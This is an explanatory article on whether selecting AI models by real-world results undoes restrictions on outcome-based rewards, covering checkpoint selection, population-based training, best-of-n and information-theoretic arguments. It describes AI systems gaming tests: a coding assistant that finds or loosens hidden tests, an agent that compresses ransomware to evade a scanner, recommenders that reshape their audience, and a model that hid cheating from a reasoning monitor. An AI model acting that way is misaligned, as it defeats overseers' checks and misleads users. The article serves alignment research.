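# How real-world results shape AI models outside the reward signal

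## Outcome rewards and the other routes by which results shape a model

AI developers control what a model learns partly by choosing what to reward. Some safety proposals would forbid or limit rewards that depend on what happened after the model acted, and would allow rewards only for steps that a supervisor judges to be good. But results also shape models in other ways. Developers compare finished models and keep the one that scores best, rework their training setups when a benchmark score is disappointing, and build the next product on the last one that sold. People disagree about whether these other routes undo the restriction on rewards.

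### How developers train a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by an international group of experts, divides the making of a model into stages, including pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other content and adjust the weights as it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for a particular task. In post-training, developers refine the base model for use, sometimes by training it to imitate good examples and sometimes by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts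 the weights to make behaviour that scored well more likely.

An agent is a model that acts in a series of steps through tools such as a browser or a command line. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training assigns reward. Suppose an episode has *T* steps and step *t* earns a reward *r*ₜ. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model to increase the total reward, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T, so an early step gets credit for rewards that arrive much later, and the model can learn to take actions that are rewarded only at the end. The horizon is how far ahead this credit reaches. With a horizon of one step, the algorithm credits step *t* only with *r*ₜ. Training that ignores later rewards in this way is called myopic. During training, developers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, any of which could become the product.

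### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

The usual distinction between outcome and process rewards goes back to *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote for the research organisation Ought in 2022. They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum. In an outcome-based system, developers optimise the system end to end and supervise its final results. In a process-based system, they break the task into steps that humans can understand and supervise the reasoning directly. For example, an outcome-based adviser for business decisions learns from business returns which trades, product launches and hires look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor who has examined them with the help of AI tools. An intermediate version would start from the same actions and use predicted long-term metrics to choose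 among several that look about equally good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most real systems to fall somewhere between the two extremes. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* similarly distinguishes feedback on the final result of written reasoning from feedback on each step, and claims that feedback on each step trains reasoning that humans endorse.

An outcome reward is a training reward that a developer computes from what happened after the model acted, such as whether the tests passed or the money came in. An approval reward is a training reward that a step earns because a supervisor judges it good without observing its consequences. That last condition matters because a person who grades steps may be judging the steps themselves or deferring to how they turned out, as Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Solving math word problems with process-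 and outcome-based feedback*. A grade that defers to how a step turned out is an outcome reward. In *MONA*, a proposal for training on approval with a short horizon, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) therefore rule out any approval that depends on directly observing what the action led to.

Approval in this sense is less demanding than Ought's ideal because it doesn't limit how much opaque thinking goes into a step. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes describes a version he credits to Holden Karnofsky, in which the model may think for five hours, unseen and cut off from the internet, and then propose sending a certain email. The supervisor scores the proposal. The scheme depends on never letting a training signal span a period in which the email was sent and answered. To show how odd this is, Byrnes asks the reader to imagine an employee who sincerely believes, at every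 email, that the world will end just before he presses Send, and that his boss will then judge him on how sensible the email looked.

Designers might train a system like that because they worry about the strategies trial and error can find. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues use the move to show that reinforcement learning will go beyond the strategies experts understand. This does no harm in Go, because the reward is winning, which is what the designers want. In most other work the reward only stands in for what they want, so a baffling strategy may be a discovery or may be reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designer would not want, and supervisors may not be able to tell which.

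The same paper describes a hypothetical agent, trained to make a profit using a computer, which discovers that it can send ransomware. A scanner for malicious code would probably catch it. But if the developers add the scanner's result to an ordinary reward, the agent may learn to compress the code until the scanner misses it. Approval rewards would give the agent no reason to compress the code, because compressed code looks no better to the supervisor than uncompressed code. This holds even if the supervisor never thought about compression, which is the main attraction of the idea.

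Direct evidence that outcome training produces reasoning that people would reject is milder. Uesato and colleagues trained some language models to imitate human solutions to school mathematics problems, and others on whether the final answer was right. Both groups got the final answer wrong about equally often (22.3% of problems for imitation and 23.5% for final-answer training). Among the solutions with a right answer, 11.4% contained a faulty step after imitation and 19.8% after final-answer training. One faulty solution, about a man changing his face mask, reaches the correct total by claiming that "there are 2 days in a day". The human raters disagreed enough that the ranges for the two error rates overlap, and a faulty step in a school mathematics problem is much less serious than ransomware. But bad reasoning seldom yields a right answer in mathematics, so Uesato and colleagues expect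 the results of the two kinds of training to differ more in other fields.

Outcome rewards also work and need little human labelling, so the restriction would have a downside. In the same experiments, final-answer training needed one to four tokens (short fragments of text) of human labelling per question, against hundreds for full solutions. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) treats outcome rewards and step-by-step rewards as common tools for training agents and works out when both lead to the same behaviour. If the step rewards, added up over the rest of the task, ever rank a worse action above a better one, a model that maximises them does worse on the final result. So a developer who gives up outcome rewards loses some performance wherever the approver misjudges, and has a motive to recover it by another route.

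### A coding assistant that never earns an outcome reward

Suppose a company builds a coding assistant and accepts the restriction in full. The assistant receives a bug report and proposes one step at a time, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a command. Before each step runs, either an experienced programmer scores it or a trained model predicts the score such a programmer would give. The step then runs and the assistant receives the output, but the output does not change the score. The horizon is one step, and no reward depends on whether the bug was fixed.

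The training run leaves forty checkpoints. The company tries each one on 500 bugs for which it holds hidden tests, and releases the checkpoint that fixes the most. The rewards in training came from approval, but the company chose among the checkpoints by results. This kind of selection is not unusual. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Uesato and colleagues selected by results even for the model whose reinforcement learning scored single steps. They trained for five rounds and kept whichever of the five models had the lowest final-answer error.

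Suppose the winner still trails a rival on a public benchmark. The engineers turn to the training environment, the set of tasks, tools and scoring rules in which the assistant practises. They add longer tasks, reword the guidelines for the approvers, retrain, and keep whichever revisions raise the benchmark score. This is hill-climbing on settings, which then shape the next set of weights. Stuhlmüller and Byun's examples of supervising outcomes include an automated relative of this practice, neural architecture search, which looks for network designs and training settings that give a low error on held-back data. By their standard, the assistant is already partly outcome-based before it has any users.

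After release, users rate the model's code with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company also runs A/B tests, in which different users get different versions, and keeps the version whose suggestions people accept more often. It may also train on the ratings. If it does, this indirect channel becomes hard to distinguish from an outcome reward, because people often rate code after seeing what it did. A legal restriction would have to specify whether such ratings count as outcome rewards.

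The assistant can also change the people whose reactions it receives. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommendation system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience into one that is easier to predict. A news outlet that publishes inflammatory material may drive moderate readers away, and their departure can register as an improvement. Something similar could happen to the coding assistant if careful programmers stopped using it and credulous ones stayed.

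In the finished product, the assistant writes twenty candidate patches for each request, runs the project's own tests on all of them and shows the user the one that does best. This is best-of-*n*, the simplest kind of search at run time. It leaves the weights unchanged but can have a large effect on the quality of the output. The imitation-trained model in the mathematics experiments got 41.1% of problems wrong when it gave one answer to each. The error rate fell to 14.8% when it wrote 96 solutions to each problem and a second model, trained on final answers, helped choose among them.

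The company stores the patches that passed and trains the next version to imitate them. This training uses no reward, so a rule about rewards might not cover it. But the data was filtered by outcome, and Uesato and colleagues say that the line between imitating such data and reinforcement learning is blurry. Their own final-answer training is an example. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, the researchers discarded those with a wrong answer, and the model learned to imitate solutions from those that remained. In their view, whether a system counts as process-based or outcome-based depends on the whole procedure that supplies the data, which the training code often does not fully describe.

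A year later, the company sells both the coding assistant and a research assistant but can afford to develop a successor to only one. It picks the assistant that earns more. Nobody discusses rewards when making this decision, but it carries that assistant's weights, data and settings forward together into the successor.

Side by side, with the frequencies that this hypothetical company might have:

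| Channel | What the company selects | Measure | How often | Can the model's behaviour affect the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint choice | Weights | Hidden tests passed | Once per training run, among 40 copies | Yes, through the code it writes, and more so if it can find the tests |
| Environment tuning | Settings: tasks, tools, scoring rules | Benchmark score after retraining | Every few days or weeks | Yes, but only by way of the next model |
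| User feedback and product tests | Versions, and data if the company trains on ratings | Ratings, accepted suggestions | Continuously | Yes, and it can also change who the users are and what they like |
| Run-time search | Outputs | The project's own tests | At every request | Yes, and it may be able to edit the tests |
| Outcome-filtered data | Training data | Whether the stored attempt succeeded | Once per training round, over thousands of attempts | Yes, and tricks that pass the tests enter the data |
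| Choice of product line | Weights, data and settings together | Revenue and use | Once per generation | Yes, but slowly, and mixed up with price and marketing |

All six measures cover whole tasks or longer stretches of use, while the assistant's reward covers one step. Suppose one checkpoint has a habit of loosening a project's tests early in a task and then passing them easily. If each step looks harmless to the approver, the habit earns no extra approval. An attempt that shows the habit could still win a best-of-twenty comparison and enter the next round of training data. The channels differ considerably in how strongly they could favour such a habit, because one involves a single choice among forty copies and another involves sorting thousands of attempts.

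### The dispute

There are four views on what happens to a restriction on reward type when results also shape the model by other routes. The first is that selecting whole models by their results restores the incentive the restriction removed, because a model whose multi-step schemes succeed will outscore one that has none. The second is that a developer who picks among a few candidates applies too little selection pressure to matter, since an elaborate scheme would have to appear among them largely by chance. The third is that results are acceptable when people judge them first, so that the model is shaped by a decision somebody understood and could have refused. The fourth is that planning and long-term goals arise whatever the reward. Byrnes expects this even of a model trained purely on approval, because predicting what a supervisor will approve already requires the model to form expectations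 about the future.

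## View one: selecting whole models by results brings back the incentive

Suppose the coding assistant often lists the files in a neighbouring folder early in a task, and occasionally finds the hidden tests this way. The approver has no reason to give the habit extra credit, but a checkpoint that has it will do slightly better when the company compares checkpoints on whole tasks. The restriction on rewards stops the training algorithm from reinforcing the habit for its usefulness, but the habit is still useful, and on view one the company's comparison selects for it instead.

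Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner acts as though it were absent, and revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Developers often hide incentives. For example, a model could raise its test score by fitting itself to the test set, so developers keep the test set out of training. Myopic training likewise hides the incentive to arrange the future. But a developer who doesn't realise that an incentive exists, or doesn't know what is hiding it, may reveal it through a change that looks harmless.

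### A hundred stamp collectors

An imaginary stamp-collecting AI illustrates the mechanism. At the end of each day, training rewards it for the stamps it got that day, so each day is an episode and nothing it does on Monday earns credit for stamps that arrive on Thursday. A hundred slightly different collectors train in parallel. Gradient descent, the usual algorithm for adjusting weights, updates each of them every 10 days. Every 50 days, a second process ranks the hundred and copies the weights of the best 50 over those of the worst 50. The training on daily rewards is the inner loop, and the ranking and copying are the outer loop.

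Say a greedy collector gets 10 stamps a day, or 500 between rankings. Another collector spends part of each day writing to dealers. It gets only 9 stamps a day for the first ten days, but from the eleventh day the dealers' replies bring its daily total to 12, and it ends the period with 570. Writing letters still lowers its reward on any given day, because that day's extra stamps would have come anyway. So each of the five gradient descent updates between rankings discourages letter-writing, while the ranking favours it. If the habit survives the updates, the number of collectors that have it can double every 50 days, and it could spread from one collector to all hundred after seven rankings.

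That is a strong condition. The example shows that the two loops have opposite effects, but only an experiment can determine which effect is stronger.

### Population-based training

Krueger and colleagues built two tiny environments in which a learner can give up some performance now to make its own future easier. They call them unit tests, and a learner fails if it makes the trade. In one of them, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays each round against its own previous move:

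| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | +½ | 0 |
| Defected | −½ | −1 |

The agent can't see its previous move, and its policy is a single number, the probability of defecting. Whatever the previous move was, defecting adds half a point to the current round's reward and takes a full point off the next round's. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −½. Despite its name, cooperating is the failure here, because training has a horizon of one round and an agent that learns only from the current round's reward should defect every time.

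The other environment is a prediction task. Each round, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero. Its loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other is exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss in the current round and makes the other number fully predictable in the next.

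For the outer loop they used population-based training, an automated method for adjusting settings such as the learning rate while many learners train in parallel. Every *T* steps, the method ranks the learners, overwrites the bottom 20% with copies of the top 20%, and randomly alters the settings. Because the copies include the weights, the method selects behaviour directly, and does so many times in a single run, whereas many methods for tuning settings influence the weights only indirectly.

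The learners almost never failed without the outer loop, but they often failed with it when the population was large, even though the reward and the loss stayed the same. Failures became more common with shorter intervals and larger populations (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners). Shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to act. A larger population is more likely to contain an outlier that does well by being far-sighted, which the outer loop then keeps and copies.

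Population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, when the ranking covers exactly what the reward covers. This is odd given the example of the stamp collectors, where the outer loop made a difference because it covered a longer period. Krueger and colleagues think correlation explains it. An agent that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating a step earlier, so it tends to benefit from its own earlier move. In their example, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns ½, and the algorithm copies it over a neighbour. In the next round, its earlier defection reduces its earnings to −½, so it drops to the bottom of the ranking and the algorithm overwrites it.

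A longer horizon in the outer loop can also produce far-sighted behaviour. In an experiment that replaced population-based training with an outer loop that raised the total reward over the last *T* steps, far-sighted behaviour appeared when *T* was greater than one but not when *T* was one. Requiring the outer loop to use the same horizon as the reward would therefore prevent this effect, but far-sighted behaviour could still arise through correlation.

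### Recommending news

The unit tests are deliberately simple, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article a user will click. Showing users an article raises their interest in similar ones and makes that type of user more or less likely to come back, depending on how much they like the article. Twenty recommenders trained in parallel, each with its own copy of the simulated users. In some runs, an outer loop ranked the recommenders by accuracy every ten steps and replaced the worse ones with copies of the better ones, without tuning any settings. Matching runs had no copying.

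The recommenders with the outer loop became accurate sooner. Their users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. A recommender might change its audience more just because it is more accurate, so the researchers also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those with the outer loop still changed their users more when accuracy was above about 60%, but changed them less when it was lower, which suggests that only fairly competent recommenders could benefit from changing their audience.

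Some of this follows from how the researchers built the simulation. Every recommender in it changes its users, even when nothing selects for recommenders that do so. The researchers also found consistent results only when the types of user were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. The experiment is good evidence that selection on accuracy can speed up a change in the audience, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real site.

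The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates *N* learners through *N* copies of the environment, with learner *i* spending step *t* in copy (*i* + *t*) mod *N*. A learner that improves its environment therefore benefits the next occupant, which is one of its rivals in the ranking. Swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level without an outer loop, although agents in small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. On the simulated news site, it did not significantly affect how fast or how far users changed under the outer loop, and without the outer loop it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies diverge, so what works with one audience may not work with another. Real groups of users would presumably diverge too.

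### Failures without an outer loop

Some Q-learning agents failed the prisoner's dilemma test even without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps an estimate of how much reward each action brings and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The researchers set the agents to ignore future rewards. If an agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn an average reward of 0 and cooperating −½, so the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that usually repeats its last move mostly experiences defection after defection, which gives −½, and cooperation after cooperation, which gives 0. Its estimates then reflect the effects of its own past behaviour, and cooperating can come to look as good as defecting.

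In 10 of 30 runs the agent settled into cooperating most of the time, and it kept doing so when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. However, they had to give the agent an artificial memory of a bad experience with defecting and start it in the favourable state, because without that kind of start it always learned to defect. Still, the result means that a one-step reward doesn't guarantee one-step behaviour, and that the choice of learning algorithm also matters.

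Alignment researchers distinguish far-sightedness that the training setup encourages from far-sightedness that arises in the model without that encouragement. If population-based training produces a far-sighted model, that is a failure of outer alignment, because the setup selected for far-sightedness. It is a failure of inner alignment if ordinary training with a short horizon still produces a far-sighted model, perhaps because a general concern for the future is simpler to learn than one that stops at the end of the episode. Removing the outer loop can fix the outer failure but not the inner one. View one concerns outer failures. The Q-learning agents also fit better in that category, even though nothing ranked them, because their cooperation came from the way the algorithm averages rewards and not from any goal inside a two-entry table.

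### Predictors that influence what they predict

The argument extends to systems that only make predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls predictions that influence outcomes in this way performative. Using a predictor with parameters θ results in a distribution of outcomes *D*(θ), and the predictor's performative risk is its average loss on that distribution.

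A developer can respond to performativity by retraining or by selection. Retraining repeatedly finds the best predictor for the outcomes that the current predictor produced, treating those outcomes as fixed. If this process settles down, Perdomo and colleagues call the result a stable predictor. Selection puts each candidate to use and keeps the one with the lowest loss on its own outcomes, so it also favours candidates whose outcomes are easy to predict.

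They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A visible sign *x* is either +1 or −1. The predictor announces that the probability of heads is ½ + θ*x*, and the true probability is ½ + μ*x* + εθ*x*, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the influence of the announcement. Each round of retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, so θ settles at μ/(1 − ε). Under selection, the expected squared error is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

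With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, for instance, the stable predictor gives a 62.5% chance of heads when *x* is +1, and heads comes up 62.5% of the time. The predictor with the lowest realised error gives 66.7%, and heads comes up only 63.3% of the time. Its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which slightly outweighs the error that the exaggeration adds. Its expected error is 0.2333, against 0.2344 for the stable predictor. Selecting for low realised error therefore favours the less well-calibrated predictor, though by a margin too small to show up reliably in a small trial. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, for suitably well-behaved losses, the distance between the stable and the selected predictor is at most proportional to ε, so a predictor with little influence on the outcome has little to gain from using that influence.

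Ordinary training doesn't find the exaggeration, and *Partial Agency* gives an informal explanation for supervised learning, where a model learns from questions paired with correct answers. Suppose a network could make a later question much easier by giving a slightly worse answer to an earlier one. Success on the later question strengthens the parts of the network that answered it, but doesn't specifically strengthen the parts that made it easy, which were penalized for the worse earlier answer. Other parts can benefit from the easier question without that penalty, so over time they crowd out the manipulation. According to the essay, manipulation could survive if the same parts happened to do both jobs, but that situation would be fragile. An outer loop removes this protection because it copies the whole network, including both the parts that make the later question easy and the parts that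 answer it.

A forecast can also be accurate and still do harm. Suppose a trusted forecaster can start a bank run by predicting one. If panic follows a forecast of panic 99 times in 100, and calm follows a forecast of calm 90 times in 100, a forecaster that starts panics would tend to score higher on accuracy. People would probably trust it, too. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* observes that a history of accuracy seems to be a reason to trust a predictor even when nobody can explain its success. Checking calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, would expose the exaggerated coin forecast but not the forecaster of panics. Calibration also doesn't guarantee accuracy where forecasts shape events. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can satisfy a strict form of calibration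 on the outcomes it shapes and still have the highest possible performative risk.

### From algorithms to developers

All of the outer loops described so far are algorithms. View one also depends on the claim that people who build AI systems do the same thing by hand. Engineers run an outer loop when they change a training setup, retrain and keep the better model, and the stamp collectors argument doesn't depend on the ranking being automatic. But engineers compare far fewer models than population-based training does, and it is an open question whether they select strongly enough to produce far-sighted behaviour.

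The experiments give some reason for doubt. Population-based training needed a large enough population and short intervals to produce cooperation, and it acted on the weights throughout the run. The company with forty checkpoints chooses only once, at the end. Its engineers act more often when they tune the training environment, but they copy settings rather than behaviour, so a far-sighted habit has to arise again in each new run. Retraining on successful attempts is closer to the experiments, because it repeatedly trains the behaviour itself into the weights.

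The incentive also depends on what the comparison measures. If every benchmark task starts from a clean copy of the environment, a habit can't raise a model's score by helping in later tasks, for much the same reason that context swapping worked in the unit tests. It can still raise the score by helping later in the same task. Approval training gives the coding assistant a horizon of one step, so even on a clean benchmark, the habit of listing neighbouring folders could help over dozens of steps beyond that horizon. Trials on live users usually have no clean copy to return to.

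People also disagree about what kind of model such selection would produce. Critics of the stamp-collector story object that the outer loop keeps behaviours that led to stamps in the past, which need not include working out which action will bring the most stamps. The selected model could be a large collection of habits of the form "in a situation like this, do that". Defenders of the story reply that the outer loop will eventually favour models that can plan, because they can adapt to a new situation without waiting for several rounds of selection. The critics doubt that this holds outside simple settings, since planning works well only if the model's estimates of value are close to the truth, and even strong Go programs misjudge some positions. The defenders answer that Go programs that plan still outperform those that don't.

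Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma result doesn't show that selection produces planners, because a policy consisting of one number cooperated, and such a policy can't plan. This is worrying for the habit of listing neighbouring folders, since selection could spread the habit without any model ever representing the hidden tests as a goal. The ransomware agent that Farquhar and colleagues imagine is a harder case for view one, because a habit can only spread once some model has it. A model that has never sent ransomware would have to think of the idea, or stumble on it, before any comparison could reward it.

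## View two: choosing among a few candidates is too weak to matter

The company with forty checkpoints tested each one on 500 bugs, for a total of 20,000 attempts. It used those results only to choose which checkpoint to release. According to view two, a single choice among forty can't add much to a model, least of all a scheme that unfolds over many steps.

One bit of information settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so five bits can single out one of 32 checkpoints. Choosing one of *N* candidates conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, which is 3.3 bits for ten candidates, 5.3 for forty, 6.6 for a hundred and 10 for a thousand. The choice conveys less if everyone expects one of the last few checkpoints to win. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run may also be so alike that forty of them offer far fewer than forty real alternatives.

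### A scheme has to be there before anyone can pick it

Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 has an elaborate scheme that always wins the comparison. The chance that ten independent candidates all lack it is 0.999¹⁰, or 99%. So the company would release a scheming checkpoint only about once in a hundred such comparisons, however well the scheme works. Much depends on how rare the trait is:

| Share of candidates with the trait | Bits needed to single it out | Chance that at least one of 10 has it | At least one of 40 | At least one of 1,000 |
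|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 65% | 98.5% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 9.6% | 33% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.001% | 0.004% | 0.1% |

Many traits vary by degree, and for these each added candidate brings a smaller gain. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 candidates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 therefore only about doubles the gain. A trait that is only correlated with the score moves less than the score does. If the habit of looking through neighbouring folders has a 0.2 correlation with the score, picking the best of 10 strengthens the habit by 0.2 × 1.54, or about 0.3 standard deviations.

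Research on best-of-*n* uses a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how much the winners, as a group, differ from ordinary draws. If we rank every possible draw from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), an ordinary draw is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, while the best of *n* falls at rank *u* with density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹) over the winners, which equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is 1.4 nats (2.0 bits) for the best of 10 and 5.9 nats (8.5 bits) for the best of 1,000. It is smaller than log *n* because sometimes none of the *n* draws lands in the top 1/*n* of the scale.

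Many papers had treated this formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound, and that it can be far too high when the model has few distinct outputs. In their example, a model produces a 0 or a 1 with equal probability and the selector prefers 1. However large *n* gets, selection can at most make the output always 1, a change of one bit, while the formula grows without limit.

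They also showed that the best of *n* candidates beats a fresh draw at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time. For forty candidates that limit is 97.6%, so choosing among them can have a large effect on the score even though it moves the distribution by less than four bits.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Outcome rewards can convey far more information than a choice among a few candidates. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of low-compute fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that an episode scored as right or wrong yields about one bit. One of the company's training runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so its rewards could convey at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained on 5.3 million episodes, so its rewards could convey about 5.3 million bits, a million times as many as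 a choice among forty checkpoints.

Thinking Machines predicted from this count that reinforcement learning would need very little room in the weights. Its researchers froze an 8-billion-parameter model, trained an add-on of about 3 million parameters, and matched the results of training the whole model. This result fits the estimate but can't confirm it, because the add-on had almost ten times as many parameters as the estimated number of bits.

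Even 320,000 bits is very little by the standards of pretraining. Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that each token offers a model about 3 bits for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning, or a million on a long task, before it learns whether it succeeded. It gets a full bit from that result only if success and failure were equally likely. A model that succeeds one time in ten gets about half a bit per episode.

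A supporter of view two can argue that the restriction on reward type removed hundreds of thousands of bits about outcomes and that choosing a checkpoint restored five. This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because Ord warns that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn, and that some bits are worth much more than others.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative reply, addresses that second point. Reinforcement learning often improves a language model noticeably within ten steps, which would be puzzling if the number of bits were what mattered. According to the essay, training a model to imitate its own successful attempts tends to work less well, even though it supplies a signal on every token. The essay's explanation is that most of the information from pretraining is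 irrelevant to the task, while every bit of the reward is about succeeding at it. A few bits are therefore enough if the pretrained model can already almost do the task, but not enough to teach a model language from scratch.

The same reasoning applies to the five bits of information from choosing a checkpoint, which are also only about results. Whether they matter depends on how far the candidates are from the behaviour in question.

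### Testing a model and training on the test

Another argument for view two doesn't depend on counting bits. Matt MacDermott, whose work is discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, argues that using a test to choose among finished models is different in kind from training on it.

He imagines developers with a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developers have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But the test is easy to get around, because for every misaligned model that fails, some small change to its weights would make it pass and leave it just as misaligned.

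Suppose the developers change the training objective to penalize failing the test. Training will probably push a misaligned model to the nearby version that passes. Passing is then almost no evidence of alignment, so the chance that the model is aligned stays at about 10%.

Suppose instead that they keep the test out of training, throw away any model that fails and start again with another idea from the list. Of every 1,000 models they might produce this way, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. They would need five or six attempts on average to get a pass, which provides only about 2.5 bits of information.

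MacDermott compares this with trying to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds". Bob puts up a poster with the same question and the prize, and the first passer-by gets the translation from a chatbot. Alice will probably find a French speaker, while Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else in the street.

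Some experimental evidence suggests that training on a test makes the test less reliable. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an OpenAI experiment in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning during training on coding tasks and penalised signs of cheating. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning. The essay concludes that such signals are much more useful for evaluation when developers keep them out of training, although it still favours training on some of them.

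MacDermott was writing about tests for misalignment, but a similar argument applies to the coding assistant's hidden tests. If the company uses the tests only to choose which checkpoint to release, no training step has adjusted any checkpoint to exploit them, though the company may happen to pick one that already cheats.

He also gives a less favourable case, in which only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass. A pass then raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. MacDermott grants that this is bad news for anyone who relies on the test. Under view two, though, the same arithmetic is reassuring, because weak selection also does little to spread bad traits. If 1% of candidates had a scheme that doubled their chance of passing, about 2% of the models that pass would have it.

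These results depend on accepting the first model that passes. If a company instead picks the model with the highest score, adding candidates takes it further into the tail of the distribution, where the mix of models can be different. Suppose 1% of candidates have a scheme that raises their score by one standard deviation. They make up 1.7% of the candidates that score above the average of the rest, but 15% of those that score more than three standard deviations above it. Reaching that range takes about a thousand candidates, so the effect hardly matters in a choice among ten but could matter a great deal in an automated search.

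MacDermott acknowledges that developers also look at earlier scores when deciding what to try next, but he thinks this is still much closer to random sampling than to gradient descent. One of his readers objects that the candidates aren't independent, since alignment may be easy enough for most ideas to work or so hard that none do. This kind of dependence makes selection weaker, whether its effect would be good or bad. If all forty checkpoints inherited a habit from the same pretrained model, or none did, choosing among them doesn't affect whether the chosen one has it.

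### Many rounds of selection

The company can get more than five bits of selection by choosing repeatedly. Twenty rounds of choosing the best of 10 candidates allow up to 20 × 3.3, or about 66 bits, enough to single out one possibility in 10²⁰. The bits add up only if each round starts from variations on the last round's winner, as in population-based training.

Even then, the rounds can build a scheme only if its parts raise the score separately. Suppose a scheme has twenty parts, and at each stage one variation in ten happens to add the next part. Each round then has a 65% chance of producing a candidate with the next part. If every added part raises the score, the model would have about thirteen of the twenty after twenty rounds. If only the complete scheme raises the score, selection doesn't favor a model with nineteen parts over a model with none, and the twenty rounds amount to 200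 independent chances of finding the whole scheme at once.

This objection to view two holds for habits that help a little from the start, such as looking through more and more of a user's files. It is much less convincing for the ransomware scheme, which earns nothing until a victim pays. Such a scheme would also be hard for gradient-based reinforcement learning to find by trial and error, so the difficulty isn't specific to selection.

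### Evolution strategies

Selection with variation and inheritance is itself a way of training a model, and recent experiments show that it works on large language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a method called evolution strategies, which needs no gradient descent. In each round they made 30 variants of a model by adding small random changes to all its weights, and they scored each variant on the same tasks. They then moved the original model by

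Δθ = (α/*N*) Σ *Z*ᵢεᵢ,

where *N* is the number of variants, εᵢ is the random change in variant *i*, *Z*ᵢ is its score (rescaled so that the scores average zero and have a standard deviation of one) and α sets the size of the step. Changes that scored above average pull the model towards them, and changes that scored below average push it away. The method doesn't work out which word or action earned the score, so it can favour anything that helps by the end of a task.

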